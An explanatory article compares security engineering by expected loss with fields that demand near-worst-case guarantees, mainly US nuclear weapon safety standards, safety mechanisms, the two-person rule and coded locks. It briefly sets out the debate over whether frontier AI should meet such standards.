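# Security fields that demand near-worst-case guarantees, and whether frontier AI resembles them

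## How ordinary security tolerates failure, and what a stricter standard means

Security engineering protects people, property and information against accident and attack. Owners usually pay for protection until more of it would cost more than the harm it prevents, and they accept the remaining risk. Banks write off some card fraud, shops accept some theft, and companies run software they know has flaws.

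A few fields work to a stricter standard, including the design and custody of nuclear weapons, the handling of the keys that encrypt state secrets, the gateways between classified and less classified computer networks, and the development of a few operating-system kernels (a kernel is the core program that controls everything else on a computer). Engineers in these fields aim at a near-worst-case guarantee, which is a justified claim that a named failure will not happen, or has a stated, very small probability, even under the worst conditions or against the worst attacker in the system's specification. Researchers disagree about whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, should or could meet such a standard.

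### Buying security by expected loss

Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, defined the risk of loss as the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability, and observed that practical security balances this risk against the cost of protection. A safeguard that makes a loss less likely is worth buying, then, if it reduces the risk by more than it costs.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) considers a hypothetical appliance maker that would lose $100 million if one of its databases were stolen. The chance of a breach is 20%, so the expected loss is $20 million. Suppose spending *z* million dollars on protection divides the chance of a breach by 1 + *z*. The first million halves the chance to 10%, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million. The second lowers the chance to 6.7% and saves $3.3 million, and the third lowers it to 5% and saves $1.7 million. The fourth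 lowers it to 4% and saves $1 million, exactly what it costs. A fifth would save only about $670,000, so the firm stops at four and accepts a 4% chance of losing $100 million.

That 4% is residual risk. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures have been applied. In a well-run organisation, someone with the authority to accept this risk does so knowingly.

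The example applies Gordon and Loeb's general model, in which *v* is the present probability of a breach, *L* is the loss, and *s*(*z*, *v*) is the probability after spending *z*. The net benefit is [*v* − *s*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, and the firm should stop spending where one more dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending can bring the probability of a breach arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. For two broad classes of the function *s*, they proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. Other authors have since extended the result to many more functions and found some for which it fails. A later version of the model also counts the losses that a breach inflicts on outsiders, which raises the limit.

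As the potential loss grows, this rule approaches a strict standard only slowly. If the database in the example were worth $100 billion, a thousand times more, and protection worked in the same way, the firm would spend $140 million and stop at a breach probability of about 0.14%. That probability is roughly 28 times lower than before but still far above one in a million. Lowering it much further would require either a still larger loss or protection that is more effective per dollar than the example assumes.

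Lampson thought perfect defences were poor value for most people. Banks have learned over a century how to make safe-deposit boxes quite secure, but the boxes are expensive and inconvenient, so customers use them only for things they seldom need and would struggle to replace. Houses have ordinary locks, which need only deter casual intruders because the police catch enough of the others to make burglary an unattractive way to earn a living. Lampson argued that national security is different because the stakes are much higher and no court will punish a foreign intelligence service. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* attributes the "colossal amounts of money" that nuclear powers spend on protection to the catastrophic harm that unauthorised use or the spread of the technology could cause.

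Yet Lampson also blamed national security for the mistaken belief that whole computer systems could be nearly perfect. Its needs had dominated research, and its cryptography could be nearly perfect, so people expected the same of entire systems. Lampson argued that this was impossible because secure systems are complicated and security gets in the way of other things that users want.

### Requirement, adversary and evidence

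People who call a system "highly secure" may mean that its owners forbid many things, that it can withstand a very capable attacker, or that there are very good reasons to trust it. A system can meet a strict standard in one of these respects but not in the others.

A strict requirement specifies only what must not happen, so a company can decree that no customer record will ever leak and then do nothing to check. A strict requirement can also allow some risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want military AI to meet the risk thresholds that engineers inherited from the early nuclear era, which allow some risk. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of about a hundredth of the smallest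 risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Starr held that society should set such limits, and that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk.

An adversary model is the set of assumptions designers make about what an attacker knows, owns and can do. The adversaries in LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* range from people with physical access to the machine to a 16-year-old at a computer in a distant country, and include testers hired by the owner. A toy example in *Nuclear Command and Control* shows how much a stricter model can matter. A commander and a subordinate agree that a genuine order is a number between 0 and 999 that leaves a secret remainder, say 12, when divided by 337. Even numbers mean one target and odd numbers another. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has one chance in 337 of forging an order, however powerful the enemy's computers.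 But an enemy who intercepts one genuine order, 12, and knows which target it names can forge another with certainty by adding 337. The result, 349, is also valid and sends the missiles to the other target.

Strict evidence concerns assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that a system does what its makers claim, as distinct from the safeguards themselves. Satisfied users provide only weak assurance because, as Lampson pointed out, a system enters very few of its possible states in ordinary use. A popular product can therefore contain thousands of bugs that hardly any users encounter but that attackers look for. The Common Criteria (2009), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, lists security functions in one part and the measures for gaining assurance in them in another.

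Strong assurance requires knowing the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and settings that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If an office network's only rule is that its machines may browse the web and use no other internet service, the trusted computing base is just the firewall, the device that filters traffic at the network's edge. If a second rule bans running downloaded programs, it also includes every browser. Lampson wrote that for security to work perfectly, the specifications of all these components must be strong enough to enforce the policy, and each component must meet its specification. Engineers had "seldom" attempted this. They normally settle for less and add defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards so that an attacker has to beat them all. Lampson wrote that this layering guarantees nothing but seems to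 help.

### What a guarantee leaves out

Even the strictest evidence supports only the claim that someone wrote down. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a builder whose program performs a dangerous action only if it receives a password. The builder proves mathematically that the program cannot act without the password and can give only two replies, one for a right password and one for a wrong one. The machine sits in a fortress behind a door with twelve keys, wired to explode if anyone breaks in through the walls.

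A cryptographer can still extract a password from a program when a sound proof covers the content of the program's replies but not their timing. Suppose the program compares a guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It then takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. By timing a great many wrong guesses, the attacker can learn the first character, then the second, and so on. This example is invented, but researchers demonstrated a timing attack on secure web servers in 2003.

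A near-worst-case guarantee is always conditional. Engineers who offer one name the failure it covers, state the conditions or the attacker it assumes, and give their grounds. An attack outside those conditions does not refute the guarantee. Within them, engineers in the strict fields do not accept successful attacks as a normal part of operating, as ordinary security practice does.

### The dispute about AI

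Some writers argue that developers must show advanced AI to be safe in the worst case. Arbital's article holds that designers should repair every "exotic" failure, much as NASA would not accept a space probe whose software crashed only when seven planets lined up, and should reject any AI that would do harm if it were all-knowing and all-powerful. *Security Mindset*, which draws on two decades of software failures, adds that programmers often needed many real examples of a flaw before they understood the proper fix, and that AI researchers will probably not get them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also asks for extremely high safety where the harm could be catastrophic, but expects to reach it by layering techniques, since no single one suffices. Others answer that working security engineers never demand worst-case safety. *What can we learn from insecure domains?*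 observes that cryptocurrency and ordinary computers have many security holes, yet people use them every day without disaster. According to *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, security professionals give little credit to an alleged flaw until someone has built a working attack, or "proof of concept" (POC), which keeps them from chasing imaginary threats. A commenter on the Arbital article argues that work on remote failures takes effort away from likely ones, so researchers should first find approaches that could work at all and apply strict standards later.

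Most security work tolerates some failure. However, as commenters on *What can we learn from insecure domains?* said, the usual examples involve losses that are small or can be put right, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. The same essay lists nuclear weapons among the error-prone systems that have somehow worked, but they fit this pattern badly because governments did not accept the usual tolerance for failure. They are among five apparent exceptions to the claim that nobody demands near-worst-case guarantees.

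Preventing warheads from detonating by accident is the clearest exception to ordinary security's tolerance of failure. Designers work to a numerical limit, and the hazards are fire, lightning and plane crashes, which do not adapt to the defence. Nuclear command must also guard against people, including insiders. Its two-person rule and coded locks have to stop a trusted officer from using a weapon without orders, but still let the weapon work when the order is genuine.

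The ciphers that protect classified communications can be good enough to defeat a foreign state's mathematicians, but clerks and couriers still have to make, carry and destroy the keys, and they can be careless or take bribes. Cross-domain guards are devices that inspect and filter data passing between networks of different classification. Isolation gives the best security, as Lampson noted, but it also stops people from sharing information. A guard's owners need the connection, so the guard must let some data through while it holds back the rest.

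The last exception is a small group of operating-system kernels, of which seL4 is the best known. Its developers used formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code satisfies a written specification. This exception has the strictest evidence of any case and comes closest to the level of assurance that Lampson found engineers had seldom attempted.

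## Nuclear warheads that must not detonate by accident

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two hydrogen bombs on board. One bomb fell free and smashed on the ground, the other came down under its parachute with little damage, and neither exploded. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts what Parker Jones later wrote about the second bomb. Jones was an engineer at Sandia, the US laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, such as switches and fuzes. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Jones had little faith in that switch, because shorted wires or human error had enabled switches of that kind on other flights.

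On 8 December 1964, during an exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base, Indiana, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in the jet blast of the aircraft ahead. Its landing gear hit a concrete manhole box, and the bomber caught fire. Parts of the weapons burned, but the contamination stayed close to the crash.

Both accidents would have been less dangerous a few years earlier. Until the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers then moved to sealed weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material inside, because they need less maintenance and are ready sooner. After that, the safety of a crashed bomb depended on its switches and sensors.

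### What the accidents taught

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that Goldsboro showed an accident can resemble intended use. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through almost the same conditions as one dropped on purpose. Many weapons carried sensors that closed a switch only at the right acceleration or air pressure, and an accidental fall could produce either. Designers also learned to assume that one accident may bring fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, all at once or in the worst possible order.

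Engineers had also trusted ordinary components too much. They assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Nobody had a technical basis for either belief, and some short circuits set off further faults. Between 1969 and 1972 Sandia heated the plastics and circuit boards that weapons commonly contained. The plastic insulated well when cool, but at high temperatures it charred and began to conduct. The tests led to what *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) calls an alarming conclusion, that engineers should expect neighbouring circuits to short together within a certain range of temperature and time. Engineers therefore could not use a circuit diagram to predict how a burning weapon would behave. Sandia urged the government to halt production of one new warhead and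 recall the few units already delivered.

Stevens, who led Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, was at the laboratory when the Bunker Hill fire happened. He remembered no particular concern among its weapon developers about how the hardware had behaved. They seem to have learned the lesson only after the later tests.

### The limits of 1968

A typical specification of the mid-1960s limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million, but it was unclear whether the limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, worried about how the public might interpret the limit. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was 10,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a hundred. According to Stevens, no one in authority could politically accept that risk.

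Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant one in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and chose a limit a thousand times lower for everyday conditions. The national risk from everyday conditions then came to 10,000 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 100,000, over the lifetime of the weapons. Walske issued the new limits in March 1968. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter whose title is the US nuclear establishment's word for safety, security and control taken together, still lists them in nearly the same form:

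- In normal conditions, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per credible accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's high explosive goes off from any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

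These limits have the form of a near-worst-case guarantee, with conditions attached. The accident must be "credible", and official documents describe the conditions each weapon may meet between the stockpile and the target. The limits for normal and abnormal conditions also apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals, so they don't protect against someone who can send those signals without authorization, whom coded locks and the two-person rule have to stop.

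The single-point rule shows how the standard moved towards the worst case. A weapon's high explosive must normally go off at several points together to produce a nuclear explosion, whereas a crash or a fire is likely to start it at one. Designers could previously argue that if a detonation at a particular point had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield, and the explosive had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting at that point, the combined chance was one in a million and the weapon passed. The 1968 wording applies the limit to a detonation at any one point, so designers can no longer factor in how unlikely the explosive is to start at the worst point. Stevens saw the older argument as an example of a basic weakness in probabilistic risk assessment, which often fails to account for how errors in the separate terms carry through to the result.

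### Why testing cannot establish one in a million

Suppose each accident has the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, and that accidents are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no detonation in *n* accidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

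Engineers would therefore have to put about three million weapons through accidents without a nuclear detonation to show by testing alone that a weapon meets the accident limit. That is 300 times the entire arsenal, using Walske's round figure of 10,000 weapons. The limit for normal conditions would require three billion weapon lifetimes without a failure.

The historical record is far too short to help. Donnell counts 32 US accidents in which a weapon's high explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. By the same formula, those 32 accidents cannot rule out a nuclear detonation probability of about 9% per accident. The record is even less informative than this suggests, because in some of the early accidents the core was not in the bomb.

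If every weapon in those 32 accidents had just met the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about 32 in a million, or one in 31,000. But nearly all of the accidents happened before March 1968, and designers had not built the weapons involved to meet Walske's limits. The figure shows how much risk the present limit would allow over such a history, not how much the country actually ran. At Goldsboro, where one unreliable switch prevented a detonation, the risk was surely much higher.

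Sandia has objections to testing besides the number of trials required. According to Donnell, it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Destroying weapons in realistic accidents costs too much, and the facilities to reproduce some accidents do not exist. Even with those facilities, no number of tests would be enough, because nobody knows which accidents will happen. The 3/*n* formula holds only if the tests are a fair sample of future accidents, and engineers have no way to draw such a sample. Engineers also cannot check each finished weapon, because checking how it withstands an accident often destroys it.

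Calculation was no better. Stevens had seen contractors claim failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ or lower that no data could support. Sandia's analysts tried a computer program on the wiring of a hypothetical electric stove, an unclassified stand-in for a weapon, and found far too many possible failure paths to examine. Although they had to satisfy a numerical limit, Stevens and a colleague in Livermore, California, eventually agreed not to attach probabilities to their safety analyses.

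### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

By mid-1969 Stevens's department had a design that did not depend on predicting the accident accurately. Its engineers had switched from asking how a weapon would behave in a fire to asking whether it would behave as they had predicted, and they looked for behaviour simple enough to predict. Published accounts describe the design under three principles.

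*Isolation* means keeping the parts essential for a nuclear detonation away from any energy that could set them off. Designers place these parts inside a barrier, in what they call an exclusion region. The barrier keeps out electrical energy from lightning, short circuits or the aircraft's own supply. As long as it holds, damage elsewhere in the weapon cannot cause a nuclear detonation.

But a completely sealed weapon would never work, so the barrier needs a rugged switch, called a strong link, that blocks energy until it receives one particular signal.

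*Incompatibility* means choosing a signal that an accident will not produce. Many older safety switches ran on ordinary 28-volt power from the aircraft, which a loose wire could deliver. A strong link responds only to a complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses, called the "unique signal". If it receives a wrong pattern, it locks in the safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links with different patterns. The pattern for the first is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it, which signals human intent. The second responds to the path the weapon should follow on its way to a target.

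*Inoperability* covers accidents too severe for the barrier. Burning jet fuel or rocket propellant can weaken even exotic alloys, and eventually the barrier or the strong link will fail. Designers therefore add a weak link to make the weapon unable to detonate before that happens. The weak link is a part needed for detonation that fails permanently in milder conditions than the strong link and the barrier can withstand. It may, for example, contain a material that melts at a known and fairly low temperature. Ideally it sits beside the strong link, so that both are exposed to the same fire.

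A dud warhead is in a safe state, meaning the feared harm cannot occur. Sandia uses the term "assured safety" when a weapon stays isolated until it has irreversibly reached that state. Engineers then only need to know which part will fail first, which is much easier to establish than how hot a fire will become or how long it will last.

### What replaces the missing tests

The design also makes the evidence easier to gather. Sandia wants safety features to be passive, so that they work without power or human action, and as few as possible, so that engineers can examine each one closely. Their behaviour should follow from basic physical properties such as melting point, conductivity and strength. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019), an MIT engineer from outside the weapons laboratories, attributes the success of the three principles to simple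 mechanical systems that could provide very high assurance. She notes that designers kept software out of this part of the weapon. Software developers can sometimes use mathematical proof instead of tests, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did.

Designers use independent safety subsystems to support failure rates too low to test directly. About 3,000 tests without a failure can support the claim that a subsystem fails in at most one accident in 1,000. Weaver explains that two such subsystems, if independent, together fail at most once in a million accidents, and that three fail at most once in a billion. On the 3/*n* rule, roughly 6,000 tests, 3,000 for each of two subsystems, could then support the one-in-a-million figure, which would otherwise take three million tests of whole weapons. Sandia requires at least three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal conditions and one for normal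 ones.

Multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities understates the risk if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 involves a fire that disables both subsystems. The weapon then fails in at least one accident in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however well each subsystem performed in its own tests. Weaver concedes that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

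Leveson describes a related problem, that accidents can happen in complex systems even when every component does its job. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a normal jolt of electrical noise as they unfolded, and the software, as its specification required, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Testing the legs and the software separately would not have revealed the danger. A warhead's safety system is less prone to such accidents because it has few parts that interact in few ways.

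At Sandia, the designers alone are responsible for proving that a weapon is safe, but reviewers inside and outside the laboratory challenge their proof from early in the design. Factories apply stricter controls to the parts that safety depends on, and the laboratories test weapons from the stockpile throughout their service to check that these parts still work as they should. Engineers also simulate accidents on computers and use physical tests to correct the models.

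The argument is strong, but nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure. It depends on the claims that the weak link fails first and that the subsystems are independent. Donnell acknowledges that every design falls short in some ways of the perfection that "assured safety" implies. Skills can also fade. Weaver reports that when the laboratories resumed major design work in the mid-2000s, after a gap of more than a decade, new engineers had to work out why their predecessors had made particular choices.

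### The weapons already in service

The new approach was ready by about 1970, but thousands of older weapons lacked it. In 1973 Bob Peurifoy became a director of weapon development at Sandia and reviewed the stockpile. He concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk, especially those on "quick reaction alert", which were loaded and ready to go. He proposed fitting the older bombs with the new safety features.

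The plan first met opposition inside Sandia. When Peurifoy's side presented it to the laboratory's top managers in February 1974, their responses ranged from indifference to hostility. Two vice presidents argued that a retrofit would make Sandia's work look imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In November Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the safety concerns in a formal letter to the government. He recommended retiring or retrofitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. In the meantime, he wrote, the Secretary of Defense should know of the risk, and the older weapons should be kept on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

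Stevens says the reply was mostly to delay by requesting detailed studies. Sandia's engineers set up an exhibition of burned circuit boards and crushed components to make their case. Two senior officials who saw it, one from the Pentagon and one from the agency in charge of weapon production, reacted angrily. By 1990 about 5,000 people had attended the briefing.

Some of the resistance was technical. The armed services needed weapons that would always work on command and never go off otherwise, and every extra switch was another part that could fail in war. The Army had objected to additional safety sensors on missile warheads for this reason in the late 1950s. Cost and competing priorities also mattered. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted the goal of a safer stockpile in principle but preferred to wait for replacements, and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with producing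 new weapons. It agreed to two of the retrofit programmes that the weapons laboratories and their parent department had proposed, asked for more study of ten weapon systems and wanted to leave out 17 others. In the end engineers carried out only three hardware retrofits.

Safety improved mainly because the services retired old weapons and bought new ones, but in 1990, more than two decades after Walske's letter, only half of the stockpile had the new features. That year Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A missile off alert. Its warhead had been on Fowler's list.

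Stevens was a leading advocate of the new design, and the account naturally favours the engineers who wanted the retrofits. Weaver, writing later and with less at stake, also reports that the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to pay for such drastic changes. No accidental nuclear detonation occurred while the older weapons remained in service, but 32 accidents without one are too few to show that waiting was safe.

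### Whether cost-benefit reasoning went away

Official policy weighs safety against effort and operational needs. Sandia's policy statement commits the laboratory to making the likelihood of unacceptable consequences "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers normally take to mean reducing a risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the gain. The statement also requires designs to be consistent with the customer's operational requirements, and a 2003 presidential directive attaches the same condition to safety measures.

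These qualifiers had practical effects. The first bomb with the new safety hardware went on alert in Europe on F-4 aircraft that were too old to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as practical. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the device when crews loaded the bomb, so in peacetime the bomb was on alert without one of its two detonation safety features. More recently, engineers modernising the B61 bomb improved its strong and weak links, but managers shelved more substantial safety improvements because of their cost and development time.

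The Department of Defense says it weighs optional safety features against performance. Some warheads, for example, do without insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by shock or heat but is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind. Designers of new warheads may not, however, exceed the numerical limits to make a weapon lighter or cheaper, and the department states that every US warhead meets those limits.

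Yet officials also made judgements about acceptable risk when they chose the numbers. An early Pentagon study assumed that Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, much like Starr's yardstick for nuclear power. It therefore recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Walske's limits were far stricter, but he too started from a national risk that politicians could accept. He also told the weapons laboratories' parent agency that the new standards should not add to the time or cost of developing weapons, and officials adopted the strict limit believing it would add almost nothing to either.

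A fixed limit makes the most difference when nobody knows the probability. Suppose an accidental nuclear explosion would do $1 trillion of damage. A weapon that just meets the accident limit carries an expected loss of $1 million per accident. If an older weapon would detonate in one accident in 1,000, its expected loss is $1 billion per accident, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could easily justify a retrofit. But officials could not tell from the accident record which figure was closer to the truth. Under a rule based on expected loss, they could have responded by commissioning another study, but under Walske's limit a weapon failed if its designers could not show that it was safe enough. The Pentagon applied the limit this way to new weapons long before it applied it to those it already owned.

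Nobody imposed the same kind of strict limit on plutonium dispersal, where it would have required large compromises in weapon design. At Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the high explosive in crashed bombs went off without a nuclear detonation and scattered plutonium. Crews at Palomares had to remove about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. A Sandia group then looked for a probability of plutonium dispersal that the public might accept, but concluded that any such target would constrain weapon design intolerably. In a separate project, Sandia studied a bomb strong enough to keep its explosive from going off in a crash. It would have been several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it.

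## The two-person rule and coded locks in nuclear command

A strong link opens for anyone who sends the right pattern of pulses, so the United States relies on two other safeguards in particular to stop people from misusing nuclear weapons. The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon. A coded lock, called a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from working until someone enters a secret number.

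### Where the locks came from

An early proposal came from Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, suggested putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that stop a weapon from firing in the wrong conditions. In a later account, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé said that US weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. He recalled recommending coded locks and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls.

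The danger was clearest at allied airfields. *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account of a visit to Germany and Turkey, where aircraft stood ready to take off with working American nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

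In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible aims for locks on nuclear weapons, in order of technical difficulty. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes his memorandum. The easiest aim was to stop one psychotic individual from using a weapon, and the second was to meet the legal and political requirements of US control. The third was to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly met the first aim. The last would need further development, so that a weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

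Kennedy signed the order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, on 6 June 1962. He chose the widest of the five programmes Wiesner had laid out. It covered every nuclear weapon that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to the crisis.

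Accounts also differ about whom the locks were meant to stop. According to the same textbook, the government told Congress that the threat was foreigners, but a deranged American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says the locks were originally meant to guard against allies. The officer's rank proves little, because Wiesner sorted his list by difficulty, not importance. But allies cannot have been the only concern, because Kennedy did not limit the order to their weapons.

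The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) followed in March, but the locks spread slowly. Twenty years later, about half of the US warheads in Europe still had simple four-digit locks, which have 10,000 possible codes. Later locks take six or twelve digits, and some disable the warhead after too many wrong guesses.

Modern weapons are also built to disable themselves when someone tampers with them. Depending on the type, a device may deform the nuclear core or blow up parts needed for detonation. One designer whom Bellovin quotes thought bypassing a lock should be extremely difficult. Designers assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its own technicians, to get one that works. They aim to defeat a thief who has the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory, and lacks only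 the code.

This adversary model is far stricter than any Wiesner thought the equipment of 1962 could satisfy. Competing agencies test the devices by trying to break into them. In one set of tests, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosive charge meant to destroy a control device. Engineers rewrote the device's software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart. Many details remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge how close the weapons come to meeting this standard.

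### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work on command and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term "always/never dilemma" for the tension between these two goals (War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*). Feaver (2017) explained that measures that serve one goal can undermine the other. If a president lets lower-ranking commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders. But someone is also more likely to fire a weapon without authorization or in the confusion of battle.

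A locked weapon is useless if its code does not arrive. To get around this, Wiesner suggested to the military that any level of command could hold the code, and that headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field in an emergency. Once the custodian had the code, the weapon would be as ready to use as it was before the lock was fitted, but also no better protected.

Requiring two officers to act together makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in 1,000 would try to fire a missile without orders, and that one in 100 would fail to act on a genuine order. If the two officers behave independently, the chance of an unauthorized launch falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, while the chance that a genuine order fails rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. That tradeoff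 is a good one in peacetime, but a commander who expects to lose missiles and radio links in the first minutes of a war may not accept it.

The military measures the "always" side regularly. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike. The armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step within the time limit. That time starts when the message is sent, ends when the weapon is released, and includes the time crews spend on permissive action links. For one radio link from command aircraft to missile sites, connectivity of 99% is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. A failure rate of one in 100 is therefore good enough for that link, whereas the probability that an accident causes a nuclear detonation must be no more than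 one in a million.

Hayes objects that Strategic Command does not combine the crews' figure with its estimates of weapon reliability. As a result, nobody can state the overall probability that an order would lead to a detonation on the target, and Hayes fears that commanders may trust the partial figures too much.

### Who counts as a second person

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) spells out the two-person rule. Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people for nuclear duties. They must also have completed surety training, know the requirements of the task, be assigned to it, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. An unqualified electrician can enter a no-lone zone to do a specific job only if a full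 two-person team escorts them.

A violation occurs when someone alone in the zone could tamper with a weapon, even if they don't touch it. A member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved, as long as it offers no access to the weapon. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance may not partner with someone inside. A team member who sees the other do something wrong must step in immediately and report it. Similarly, the people who install the Air Force's tamper-evident seals do not also store and count them.

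Crews may depart from the rule only if the safety rules for a particular weapon system specifically allow it, or if an emergency poses an immediate threat to people or to the security of a weapon. Exercises of the war plan do not count as emergencies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced the 2013 instruction and has a chapter on the two-person rule.

The rule works only if a partner would recognise sabotage. Someone who has studied a weapon's weaknesses could perhaps exploit them in front of a colleague who has not. The Department of Defense's instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars such people from two-person teams that could give access to a weapon. The ban covers anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about the vulnerability of nuclear weapons to a deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to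 bypass their safeguards. The armed services must keep track of everyone who has been briefed on these secrets. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) already contained the ban.

### The eight zeros

In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn separate keys within a short time. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes that the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. But Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, wrote that, from what he had read, launch officers independently worked out how one person could turn both keys. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that one crew member often slept during the shift, which broke the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored the breach.

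A coded lock would have stopped a lone officer who could turn both keys, provided the crew did not already have the code. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off the decision on locks for the missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. Blair later alleged that when the missiles got a coded switch, the Air Force set it to eight zeros and left it there until 1977, because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. Bellovin adds a political reason, that senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them.

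The military denied the story, telling Congress that no such code had ever "been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair responded by citing Air Force documents. According to a 1973 technical manual for crews, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other number. Unlock codes first appeared in the March 1978 edition.

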